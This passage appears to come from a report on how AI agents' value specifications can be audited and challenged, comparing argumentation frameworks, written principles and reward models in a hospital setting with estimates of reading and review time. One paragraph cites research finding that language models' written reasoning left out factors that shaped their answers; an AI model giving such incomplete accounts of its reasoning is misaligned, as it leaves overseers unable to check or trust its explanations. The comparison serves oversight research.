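None of these papers tests whether the people affected by a decision can find what is wrong with it. Freedman and colleagues, Yin and colleagues, and Dejl and colleagues leave user studies to future work. Vasileiou and colleagues list as open questions how easily people can locate and correct mistakes, whether the corrections propagate correctly, and whether inspecting the arguments takes longer than doing the work alone.

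### Written principles and learned reward models

The alternatives also have problems. One alternative is a written statement of principles, like those Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models. Another is a reward model, a neural network that learns from people's judgements to score possible responses. Developers use these scores to train an agent.

A statement of principles is the easiest to read as a whole. At 240 words a minute, a 10,000-word document takes about 40 minutes to read, while the 200,000 words of the middle specification would take 14 hours. The public can learn from the short document roughly what the agent should value, and can object to a principle directly. But a phrase such as "respect privacy unless there is a strong reason not to" does not settle most of the hospital's disputes, so people who have read every word may still disagree about what the agent will do.

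A statement of principles is weaker at explaining individual decisions. An agent can cite the principle it followed, but nobody can easily check that this principle produced the decision. Dejl and colleagues point to research in which language models' written reasoning left out factors that had affected their answers. An argumentation framework does better, provided the agent computes its decisions from the framework. If developers only used the framework to train a language model, it would lose that advantage and become a very long statement of principles.

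A reward model is the hardest to check and to challenge. It produces a score without a reason, and a person would learn almost nothing from reading its millions or billions of parameters. Someone who disagrees with a score can add a new judgement to the next round of training, but this may not change the score and may change others.

The advantages of this approach are that nobody has to write 9,900 arguments and that the model can pick up preferences people recognise but cannot put into words. Running the model on 30,000 test cases also takes little compute, although people still have to decide which scores are wrong. The sampling arithmetic is the same for all three approaches, but with a framework, an auditor who finds a fault can often trace it to a particular argument.

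Developers could combine the approaches by publishing a short statement of principles, linking each argument in the framework to the principle it serves, and testing both on a large set of cases. The public could then read the principles, and a patient could trace the reasons for a decision back to those principles. Somebody would still have to check that the arguments are faithful to the principles, which would take one person about 330 hours for 9,900 arguments at two minutes each.
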